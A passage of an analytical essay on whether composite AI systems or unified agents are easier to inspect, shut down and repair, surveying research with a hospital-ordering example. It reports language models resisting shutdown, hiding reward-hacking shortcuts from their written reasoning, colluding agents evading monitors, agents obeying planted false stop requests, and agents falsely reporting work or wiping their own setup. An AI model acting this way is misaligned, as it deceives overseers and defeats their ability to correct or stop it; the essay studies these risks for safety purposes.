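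A probe trained with refusers among its honest examples separated the two groups perfectly. But most of what it detected was the instruction given to the agents, which an operator may be able to read without a probe. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction from the text the agents were processing, the probe's score fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

The decision itself still left some trace. Mohsin and Rahman gave other agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to join in, and trained a probe on their choices. With the instruction removed, the probe scored 0.73. When used to flag whole committees, with the instruction left in, it caught 45% of attempted collusion at a threshold that also flagged 1% of honest committees. If one committee in a hundred colluded, checking 10,000 committees would produce 45 true alarms and 99 false ones. The probes scored 0.995 on agents trained to collude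 without any instruction, although part of that score may come from other traces of the training.

These monitors need the activations of every agent in every round, but a hospital that bought its four components from four firms would usually get only their outputs. Even a perfect collusion monitor would raise no alarm about the hospital's shortages, because it detects components that share a hidden aim, and the forecaster, buyer, planner and checker share none.

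### Messages that people can read

So far the composite looks harder to inspect than a single model, but it has the advantage that its components must communicate through channels a person can read. These carry the forecaster's requests, the buyer's orders and the planner's refusals. Anyone who saw both the stock count and a note from the buyer that it was waiting for a discount could foresee the first shortage without examining the internals of any model.

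Narrow tasks also make components easier to inspect. The checker receives a request and an invoice and decides whether to pay, so a tester could run thousands of pairs through it in an afternoon. Pairing an invoice for 480 cartons with a request for 120 would reveal that the checker stops payment on bulk orders. But the tester has to know that the buyer saves up requests and orders in bulk to think of that pair. Tests of a single component are therefore most useful when the tester has also read what the other components send it.

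Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose building a system around this advantage. They warn that a trained model may pursue goals that nobody specified and that its stated outputs don't reveal. They would instead train a predictor that has no goals and only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Any pursuit of goals happens in the ordinary program code around it, which people can audit. The predictor also estimates the harm an action could do so that the code can block it. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof does not extend to everything people might build with one. It supports keeping a composite's goals in readable code, which is a stricter condition than having several components.

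A single model can also produce readable text, since many write out their reasoning before they act. How far that text can be trusted depends on how the developer trained the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from the company's released models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes this as an accident.

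During the run, signs of such shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer. Someone who counted only those words would have thought the problem had more than halved. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

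The run shows that written reasoning can become less reliable without anyone intending it, and that an inspector who read only the text would see little sign of the change. Reading the reasoning would still have been worthwhile, because the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. The run does not show that the model had a secret long-term aim.

Some models may also be able to control their written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong form of this control, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test for it did not yet exist. Future models may also put less of their reasoning into words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model work partly outside the usual sequence of reasoning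 steps.

The same problems can affect composites. If the hospital tuned its components by penalising every message that mentioned splitting an invoice, the components might keep splitting invoices but stop mentioning it. Rose and colleagues cite earlier work in which badly chosen training incentives led models to hide information in ordinary-looking text, and rewording the messages did not reliably remove it. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, no colluder argued publicly for the group's chosen option in 57% of attempts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, even a reader with perfect knowledge of every agent's public position would have caught only 5% of attempts. Agents may also stop using the official channels, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

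Fixed formats leave less room for hidden messages. An order that must be a whole number from 1 to 1,000 can carry about 10 bits of information, whereas a paragraph of free text can carry hundreds. Two components could still use a number as a signal, for example by giving an order for 481 cartons a different meaning from one for 480, but an operator could prevent this by allowing orders only in lots of 20. Engineers lose part of this protection if they let components write to each other in free text because it is more flexible.

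### What the inspector needs

A composite is easier to inspect than a unified agent when its components are simple programs or tightly restricted models that communicate only through messages in fixed formats. The inspector must also be free to run all the components together.

The most useful things for inspecting a unified agent are a written record of what its developer scored it on and access to its weights and training data. The hospital's manager can explain the agent's under-ordering just from knowing what it was scored on. If the agent were a general-purpose model with an unknown training history, the manager would need an audit, and in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the auditor failed to find the answer in 42% of runs even with the best tool.

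A composite of four such models would be even harder to inspect. If each component had a hidden aim and each audit had an independent 58% chance of finding it, all four audits would succeed only about 11% of the time (0.58⁴). Even then, the inspector would have to run the components together to find the shortages.

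## Which kind of system would accept being stopped or changed?

An inspector who finds a wrong goal has done only part of the job, because somebody still has to change it. With most software an engineer just stops the program and edits it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether this would still work on a system capable enough to interfere. They call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

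- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as an off switch when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

A coherent agent with the wrong goal has a reason to fail all four. Suppose the hospital's manager notices that the unified agent orders too little saline, and decides to add postponed operations to its score. The new version would order 100 cartons a week and spend more. That is a worse result by the agent's present score, so an agent that could foresee and prevent the change would score better by preventing it. The agent needs only a goal that extends past the date of the change, not a fear of death. Understanding what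 the manager really meant wouldn't help, because the agent acts on the score it has.

### The price of a shutdown

Soares and colleagues concentrate on shutdown, the crudest form of correction. One reason to start there, according to *Human Control* (2023), is that a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist anything further.

An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from its normal work and thinks there is a 50% chance of a press. It can leave the button alone, or give up one point from its work to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. A shutdown earns a fixed reward, whatever the agent did before.

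| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely (10%) | Make a press likely (90%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5.0 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

With no reward for shutting down, the agent expects 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points if it interferes and 0.5 × 10 = 5 if it doesn't. With a reward of 20, it does best by getting somebody to press the button, and it might do something alarming to make that happen. Soares and colleagues prove that the first problem arises in general when the reward is too low, and the second when it is too high.

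In this example, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 would keep the agent away from the button. That range exists only because the agent loses a whole point by interfering. As that loss falls towards zero, the range shrinks to exactly 10, the value of the agent's normal work. If a new supplier then made that work worth 15 points, a reward of 10 would be too low.

Soares and colleagues also doubt that penalties for deception would solve the problem. An agent that gains from misleading its programmers would still have a reason to look for deceptions the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Making the agent unsure of its own goal is not enough either. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to be, might study which drugs best produce it and resist anyone who tried to stop it handing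 them out.

### An agent that doesn't prefer a longer run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, traces the difficulty of making agents accept shutdown to completeness, one of the four axioms of coherent preference. An agent with complete preferences can be neutral between a short run and a long one only when the two are exactly equal in value. If the long run is even slightly better, the agent prefers it and so has a reason to resist shutdown.

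Thornley therefore proposes to train agents whose preferences are deliberately incomplete. Such an agent has "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), meaning that it has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are. "Preference" here describes only behaviour, and an agent that lacks a preference between two options chooses between them at random.

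Thornley's main example is an agent that has ended up caring only about paperclips. It can either allow a shutdown or put one paperclip's worth of effort into making an early shutdown less likely.

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Allow** | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| **Resist** | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

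An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing it yields 1.2. A POST agent compares the two options separately for each possible shutdown time. If shutdown comes early, allowing it yields 1 paperclip and resisting yields 0. If shutdown comes late, allowing it yields 3 and resisting yields 2. Allowing is better in both cases, so the agent allows shutdown, even though nobody has corrected its goal of maximising paperclips.

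The argument assumes that an agent won't give up resources to swap one outcome for another when it has no preference between them. Thornley compares such an agent to a customer who likes every flavour in an ice-cream shop equally and lets a wheel pick one. The customer would not bribe the seller to rig the wheel. Resisting shutdown is like offering that bribe, because it nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power.

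To train such an agent, developers reward it less for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length and hide its earlier choices from it, so that its best policy is to choose between lengths at random. Thornley and colleagues have made this work in simple agents. The agent should not then resist shutdown at random in the real world, because no action there guarantees a run of any particular length. It acts like a maximiser convinced that it cannot affect when it will be shut down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a similar separation, in which preferences about shutdown are independent of all other preferences.

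Giving up one kind of coherence may therefore make an agent easier to correct. Thornley's agent violates completeness, and Thornley shows that it also violates independence. It is otherwise single-minded, pursuing paperclips competently and in the same way every time. The hospital's composite is incoherent in a different way, and the conflicts among its parts do not make it indifferent to when it stops. The benefit comes from one carefully placed gap in the agent's preferences, so it is not evidence that incoherence in general makes a system easier to correct.

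The proposal also has gaps. The paperclip agent might build a factory on top of its off switch because the site is convenient. Thornley would provide several switches to prevent this. Before learning whether a venture has gone well, the agent might also build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if it has. Thornley expects this to be rare because the agent would usually have to give up too much to do it. If the agent makes helpers by copying itself, the copies will accept shutdown too. But the proposal covers only shutdown, not the other conditions that Soares and colleagues set, such as repairing safety measures.

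### Objections to the shutdown problem

Some philosophers think the danger of resistance is overstated. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a model by Turner and colleagues in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. The agent would have further choices in either room but none after shutdown, so entering a room is better for most goals. This would lead to catastrophe only if the agent also regarded disempowering humanity as necessary to avoid shutdown.

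Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that the formal arguments describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog wants to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. People also seldom make an urgent request without a reason, so an agent that cares about human welfare should conclude from such a request that carrying on may be dangerous.

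How much this helps depends on what the agent cares about. The hospital's agent is scored only on costs, and an urgent request from the manager doesn't change those. A language model trained to follow instructions is more like the dog. Thorstad accepts that nobody can yet build an AI that always does what people want, but thinks an AI indifferent enough to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning would be a far more extreme failure.

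Thorstad also objects that POST makes agents less useful, a loss known as a safety tax. In a test by Cullen and colleagues, agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that lengthens the game. In Thorstad's version, a normal agent presses the button to reach more coins, but a POST agent chooses at random between a two-step game and a five-step game, and would do so even if the longer game offered a thousand times as many coins.

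That loss is partly the purpose of the design, since an operator may not want an agent to decide for itself how long it runs. One of Thornley's own examples is more troubling. An agent can earn a user \$1 honestly and almost certainly stay in use to earn another \$100, or it can steal \$2 and almost certainly be shut down. Honest work earns \$100 on average and theft earns \$3. The POST agent still steals, because theft earns a dollar more for any given length of run. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it not to steal. This is a good answer for a \$2 theft, but shutdown and retraining are a poor remedy for harm that people cannot undo.

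### Shutdown tests on language models

Thorstad describes the best-known experiment, by Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

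An instruction to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction outranked all others brought its rate down to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions also explained how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore seems to come from a conflict between an order to finish the task and an order to stop. If so, a hidden will to survive is less of a worry, but an operator could still have trouble stopping an agent in the middle of a job.

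Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested newer models on more realistic work in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents doing software tasks and looked at the next response. Agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the right person. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, agents refused, postponed stopping or carried on in 0.8% of cases on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

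The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and in some of these they hid a false stop request in a file or query result that the agent read while working. The results for the tasks with the 3.6% rate were:

| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without it | Obeyed a false request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
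| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An agent that cannot tell who is asking tends either to refuse people with legitimate authority or to obey people without it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same theoretical distinction between a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, and a submissive one, which follows anybody's instructions, including malicious ones.

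Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure, since 61% of the agents that failed to stop in the developers' sessions had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some kept working to finish the task first. Others agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which the researchers counted as a failure. On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most of the agents that failed to stop issued their next command without refusing the request, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

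Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would pass their test perfectly. The agents they tested were also pursuing tasks they had just received, and an agent with a misaligned goal from training might behave differently.

### Stopping a composite

In these experiments, one agent receives one request. In the hospital's composite, the forecaster, buyer, planner and checker have no joint plan that a shutdown would interrupt, and their fixed rules don't take shutdown into account. This is an advantage over a unified agent that looks ahead. The advantage would weaken if the four were language-model agents that planned how to raise their scores, because each could earn points only while the system was running and would therefore have something to lose from a shutdown.

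A composite can also be hard to stop even when no component has any reason to resist. Engineers often write software that restarts a program when it stops responding, because that usually means it has crashed. Suppose each of the hospital's four components checks the others once a minute and restarts any that have stopped. A manager who shuts them down one at a time, two minutes apart, will never stop the composite, although each component shuts down immediately when told to. The manager has to disable the restarts first or stop all four before any of them runs its next check.

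Backups can undo a correction in the same way. If the manager changes the buyer's score and the buyer later crashes, the system may restore a backup that still has the old score.

Often, no single component's shutdown would end the activity. In the Hugging Face incident, most assignments did not come from the coordinating agent, so stopping that agent would probably have left most of the attack in progress.

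Stopping the system is harder still if its components have different owners. If four firms run the four components, the hospital's manager has to persuade the first firm before asking the other three to stop. The firm that runs the buyer might want it to keep ordering because of a contract with the supplier. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that even a single agent usually serves several parties, such as its developer, operator and user, and that deciding whose interests come first is partly a question of governance. A component could let its own firm stop or change it at any time and still ignore the hospital's requests.

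### Do corrigible parts make a corrigible whole?

The hospital example shows that a composite can get worse even when every component accepts a correction or is unaffected by it. Suppose the manager tells the forecaster to stop exaggerating and request the 100 cartons a week that the wards really use, and the forecaster complies. The buyer still waits until it has requests for 480 cartons, which now takes five weeks instead of four. The original stock of 300 still runs out after three weeks, so the wards go without saline for two weeks instead of one.

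*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent with five separate scores. From highest weight to lowest, they reward it for waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a safety failure. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy for such an agent is to wait for approval, tell the truth and leave the switch alone. Over several rounds, the proof also covers agents that the original agent creates, as long as each inherits the same five scores, and it allows for small errors in learning the scores.

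The conditions for several rounds are strict. Each safety margin must be larger than

2*B* × γ ÷ (1 − γ)

which is the most that later rounds could matter to the agent. Here γ is the value it places now on a point it will receive next round, and *B* is the sum of the five weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the task's largest possible value. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is smaller than the fourth weight. Because the weights fall in order, *B* is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ ÷ (1 − γ) is less than 1, which means that γ is below 1/9.

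The multi-round proof thus applies only to agents that care very little about the future, and those have little reason to resist shutdown anyway. Nayebi's upper limit on the chance of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so for a long job it soon exceeds 100% and becomes uninformative. Real agents might fail much less often than the limit allows, but the theorem doesn't show this.

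The other obstacle for composites is that their parts may not inherit the same scores. A hospital that buys components from four firms gets whatever each firm built in, whereas an agent that creates its own helpers can pass its scores on to them. Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions. This limit applies to unified agents as much as to composites, but checking behaviour over a limited number of steps remains feasible.

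*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two agents that act side by side. It starts from the "off-switch game", in which an agent defers to a person because it is unsure what the person wants. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. Taking it without asking is worth 0 on average. Asking a person who always knows the answer is worth 5, because the person blocks the action when it is bad. Asking a person who guesses is also worth 0.

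In the two-agent version, each agent can take either of two actions or ask the person to choose. Dable-Heath and colleagues call the pair corrigible only if the game has only one equilibrium, in which both agents ask. In an equilibrium, neither agent would gain by changing its choice alone. When each agent's best action did not depend on the other's, both asked under a range of conditions. When the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, a more reliable person could sometimes make an agent less inclined to ask. A designer who had tested each agent alone would not expect this.

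The model covers one decision by two agents, with a person who follows a fixed rule. It also deals with asking for guidance, which is different from obeying a shutdown. Dable-Heath and colleagues think deference would probably weaken with more agents and more possible actions, because the person's answer would give each agent less information. They leave open whether agents that keep learning might learn to stop asking.

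### One switch or many

An operator who stops a composite part by part succeeds only if every part stops. In the harder tests by Biyani and colleagues, agents failed to stop an average of 3.6% of the time. If four agents each failed independently at that rate, at least one would carry on about 14% of the time. With 100 agents, the figure is 97%. But copies of one model might all stop or all carry on, which would make complete success more common but also make it more likely that many agents carried on at once.

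The alternative is to cut off something that all the parts need, such as computing power, network access or money. If every saline order has to go through one purchasing account, the manager can stop new orders by suspending that account, no matter which components are running or how often they restart one another. This works before anyone knows which part is at fault, as the pause in trading did during the Flash Crash.

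But the switch must control every payment route. A unified agent that planned ahead might open a second account in case it lost the first, while a composite could have one because one of the four firms set it up for its own component and nobody told the hospital. The switch also can't recall a payment that has already gone out.

Stopping everything can do harm too. If the manager suspended the account with 80 cartons in the storeroom, the wards would run out within a week. The hospital would need a fallback, such as a standing order for 100 cartons a week that a person controls. Stopping only the buyer and placing its orders by hand would be less disruptive, but the manager would have to know that the buyer was the problem.

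A shared switch also makes a false alarm more harmful. If any component could use the switch, someone who fooled one component with a planted message could cut off the whole hospital's saline. The hospital could let each component stop itself but allow only identified people to suspend the account.

When the components belong to different firms, there may be no resource that one person controls. The manager can still withhold the hospital's money and data, which would stop the composite from buying anything for the hospital even if its parts kept running elsewhere.

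## Can the faulty part be found and repaired?

Stopping a system only gains time, because the hospital will still need saline next week. To repair the system, someone has to notice that it is failing, locate the cause, change the part responsible and check that the whole still works. Resistance to correction affects only the third step, so a repair can fail at any of the others even when nothing resists it.

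### Noticing the failure

Many failures of composites take longer to notice because the system doesn't crash. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 failures of composites, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. In 51% of them, the system passed all its health checks but kept giving wrong answers. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. The true share of silent failures is probably higher, since the collection contains only incidents that somebody noticed and explained.

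One company's system answered questions using stored documents. An embedding model turned each document and each question into a list of numbers, and the system retrieved the documents whose numbers were closest to the question's. A scheduled job then switched to a different embedding model for the documents but not for the questions, so the two sets of numbers were no longer comparable. For nine days, until a user complained, the system retrieved irrelevant documents and wrote fluent answers from them.

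Checks on what passes between components can catch such failures sooner. Paul and Nandy found that these checks caught 73% of silent failures in a test system with six components. A unified agent has no such internal boundaries, so a manager can check only its inputs and outputs. That would be enough for the hospital's unified agent, because comparing its orders with what the wards use would reveal the missing five cartons in the first week.

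### Which error is to blame?

Failure attribution means identifying which component, at which step, caused a system to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give it a formal definition. They take the log of a failed run and imagine correcting one action. Everything before that action stays the same, and everything after it adjusts to the correction. If the run would then have succeeded, the action was a decisive error:

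Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0

Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest.

Suppose the hospital's buyer now orders every week and must query any request below 50 cartons. The storeroom is nearly empty. On Monday the forecaster drops a zero and requests 10 cartons instead of 100. On Tuesday the buyer orders 10 without querying the request, and the wards run out. Correcting either error would have prevented the shortage, so both are decisive, and under the "earliest" rule the fault lies with the forecaster.

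That choice is a convention, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different one in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. If a later component is supposed to catch an error and misses it, they blame the later component, which here is the buyer. The hospital's manager might reasonably start with the buyer too, because a working query would catch any request that was far too small, whatever the cause.

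The definition also locates the fault in an action when the real trouble may be a rule. In the original cycle of shortages and gluts, placing one order earlier would have prevented one shortage, but the buyer would then have gone back to waiting for its discount. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. It distinguishes this from cases where the record is incomplete, or where the decisive step is hard to identify even in a complete record. Better record-keeping can help with those cases but not with diffuse causation. Repair may still be possible. The hospital's manager could probably end most of the swings by making the buyer order every week, even though the buyer was only one of their causes.

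Experts often disagree about where a run went wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts label 289 runs independently, and the experts differed on the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas about how the task should have been done. If the agents start by writing code, an expert who expected them to search the web first will see a mistake where another sees a sensible decision.

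*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click a button that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Blaming either agent alone would be misleading, and someone repairing the system would want to change both.

### How well can AI find the fault?

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels.

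Language models could do this work much more cheaply, but in 2025 they did it badly. The best method for finding the responsible agent, which gave the model the whole log at once, was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the faulty step, which went through the log one step at a time, was right 14.2% of the time. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, the models almost never found the faulty step.

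Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on the benchmark's longer logs, which average 29 steps, and on its shorter ones, which average 9:

| Model | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o in 2025, best method for each column | 55% | 9% | 54% | 26% |
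| Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 36% | 67% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 39% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68% | 36% | 65% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 25% | 62% | 51% |

The test sets were small. Judging by the percentages, they appear to have contained 28 long logs and 63 short ones. If so, Opus 5 found the right step in 10 of the 28 long logs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 54%, and Opus 4.8's lead over it is one log. The high scores for naming the agent also call for some caution, because all the long logs come from one system, Magentic-One. Its web-browsing agent was at fault more often than any other, so a model could do fairly well by naming that agent whenever it was unsure.

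Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases and found that 14 had uncertain labels. GPT-5 chose the same faulty step as the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small open models' activations contain more information about the fault than their answers do. Qwen 7B correctly named the faulty step in at most 14% of the short logs and 7% of the long ones, while a probe of its activations identified the step in 48% and 29%. The researchers then strengthened the link between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write its answer, which raised the model's accuracy to 30% on the short logs and 11% on the long ones.

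The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the model had to answer without them. The probe could have picked up general patterns, such as a tendency for errors to come early, that are little help in identifying what went wrong in a particular run. But the higher scores after the intervention suggest that at least some of the information was available to the model.

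### Is a single agent easier to diagnose?

Who&When has no single-agent control, so its low scores don't show that composites are harder to diagnose than unified agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* correctly calls it "trivial" to identify the responsible agent when there is only one, but anyone repairing that agent still has to find out what it did wrong and when.

A fair comparison would give the same tasks to both kinds of system and have the same people or models diagnose the failures. The nearest substitutes are two studies that include both kinds but give them different tasks. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures from two multi-agent systems and from SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, labelled 170 failures, including some from a single customer-service agent in a test called τ-bench. The table gives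 the share of faulty steps that each study's automated method located:

| Study | System | Kind | Faulty steps found |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Chen and colleagues | Captain-Agent | Several agents | 32.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Magentic-One | Several agents | 33.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | SWE-Agent | One agent | 34.1% |
| Barke and colleagues | Magentic-One | Several agents | 36.4% |
| Barke and colleagues | τ-bench agent | One agent | 42.7% |
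| Barke and colleagues | Flash | Several agents | 82.5% |

The length of the log seems to matter more than the number of agents for finding the faulty step. Flash, which diagnoses faults in cloud services, has several agents, but its typical run has only three steps to choose from, compared with 36 for τ-bench and 33 for Magentic-One. Barke and colleagues' experts also spent about as long on each kind of run, averaging 20 minutes for τ-bench, 22 for Flash and 24 for Magentic-One.

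These figures give little support to the idea that having several agents makes the faulty step much harder to find, although differences between the tasks could be hiding an effect. They also come from teams whose members all worked on the same task. None of the studies involved diagnosing a composite like the hospital's, in which each component scored well on its own measure while the whole system failed.

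### Missing and false records

Someone repairing the system needs to know what each component received as well as what it did. The buyer ordered 10 cartons because the forecaster requested 10, but the order alone looks like the buyer's mistake. Chen and colleagues' method found the faulty step in 17% of cases when it had only the agents' outputs, and in 30% when it also had the inputs and the system's configuration.

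Agents can also put false statements into the record. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts, chat channels, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. One researcher asked an agent owned by someone else to delete an email containing an invented password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email set-up, then reported that the password was gone. The owner could still see the email in the online mailbox and had to reinstall the agent's email software.

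In their case studies, Shapira and colleagues found several instances of agents reporting work they had not done. They point out that people and other agents may base later decisions on these false reports. They did not try to measure how often agents make them.

A unified agent can also make a false report, as the agent that wiped its email set-up did while acting alone. In a composite, the error can spread to other parts before anyone checks it. If the hospital's buyer reported an order it had never placed, the forecaster might stop requesting saline and the planner might keep shelves free for the delivery. Their records would accurately show sensible decisions, and the trouble would seem to start with a late supplier.

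A composite can also make a false report easier to expose if another component has its own source of information. The hospital's checker would receive no invoice for the missing order. But agreement between components is weak evidence if they rely on the same source. In another case study, two agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both messaged the owner's chat account to check and accepted the reply, although an impostor would have given the same answer.

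### Replacing one component

Once somebody has found the fault, a composite has an advantage, because an engineer can replace one component and leave the rest alone. Ma and colleagues noticed that Magentic-One's web-browsing agent kept failing because it could not jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files properly. They fixed both problems without changing the other agents, and the system could then solve three tasks on which their earlier repair attempts had been inconclusive. If a replacement works badly, the engineer can restore the previous version.

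Separation also limits the damage while the repair is under way. Paul and Nandy gave each component in their test system its own share of memory, network connections and other resources, so that a failing component could not use up what the others needed. A fault then affected 28% of requests, down from 78%.

But the other components may depend on the part that has changed. The company whose answers were wrong for nine days had replaced an embedding model. The new one would have caused the failure even if it had no defects, because it differed from the model that handled the questions.

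Average scores can hide this kind of damage. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) explains that an updated component may be no worse on average and still change individual decisions further along. Suppose the hospital's old and new forecasters are each right in 95 weeks out of 100, but wrong in different weeks. The new forecaster is then wrong in five weeks that the old one got right. If the manager had arranged extra deliveries for the old forecaster's bad weeks, the new one would cause shortages that the old one did not.

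Screening catches some bad replacements. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a system that checks new robot components before use. It accepted all 18 sound components and blocked 18 of 24 faulty ones. The six it missed made up a quarter of the components it accepted. The designers rely on later trials, monitoring and rollback to deal with faulty components that get through.

Rolling back a component does not undo the effects it has already had. If the hospital went back to an earlier version of the buyer, the 480 cartons already ordered would still arrive. Other components may also have adapted to the fault. After the first shortage, the forecaster began requesting 200 cartons a week to make up for the buyer's delays. If the manager then installed a buyer that ordered promptly, it would order 200 cartons a week, twice what the wards use, until the planner blocked further requests.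 The manager would have to reset the forecaster at the same time.

### Retraining the whole

The hospital's unified agent has no separate buyer to remove, and no single part of the model that an engineer could replace to stop it under-ordering. The manager could add a line of ordinary code that raises every order to at least 100 cartons. This would work immediately, but the agent might still economise in some other way at the wards' expense. The developer could make a more thorough repair by adding postponed operations to the score and retraining the agent.

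To retrain the agent, the developer only has to recognise that the score is incomplete, without finding the step at which the agent went wrong. If 200 hospitals used the same agent, a single update could also correct every copy, whereas 200 composites with different combinations of components might each need their own repair and tests. A bad update would reach every hospital just as easily, so the developer would do well to try each update in a few hospitals first.

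The side effects of retraining are harder to confine because the same parameters serve many tasks. The version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, for example, also stopped describing itself consistently. Retraining can also hide a fault, as when Google's accidental penalty led a model to mention fewer of its shortcuts.

When all the components of a composite run on one language model, an engineer can still rewrite one component's instructions without affecting the others. But if the fault is in the model itself, all the components may share it, and replacing the model changes all of them at once.

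### Checking the repair

A system may work after a repair only by chance. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems. When they reran the same task unchanged, the same failure came back only 68% of the time, even with the model's sampling temperature set to zero. A tester who tried a repair that did nothing, ran the task once and looked only for the original failure would therefore have about a 32% chance of thinking the repair had worked.

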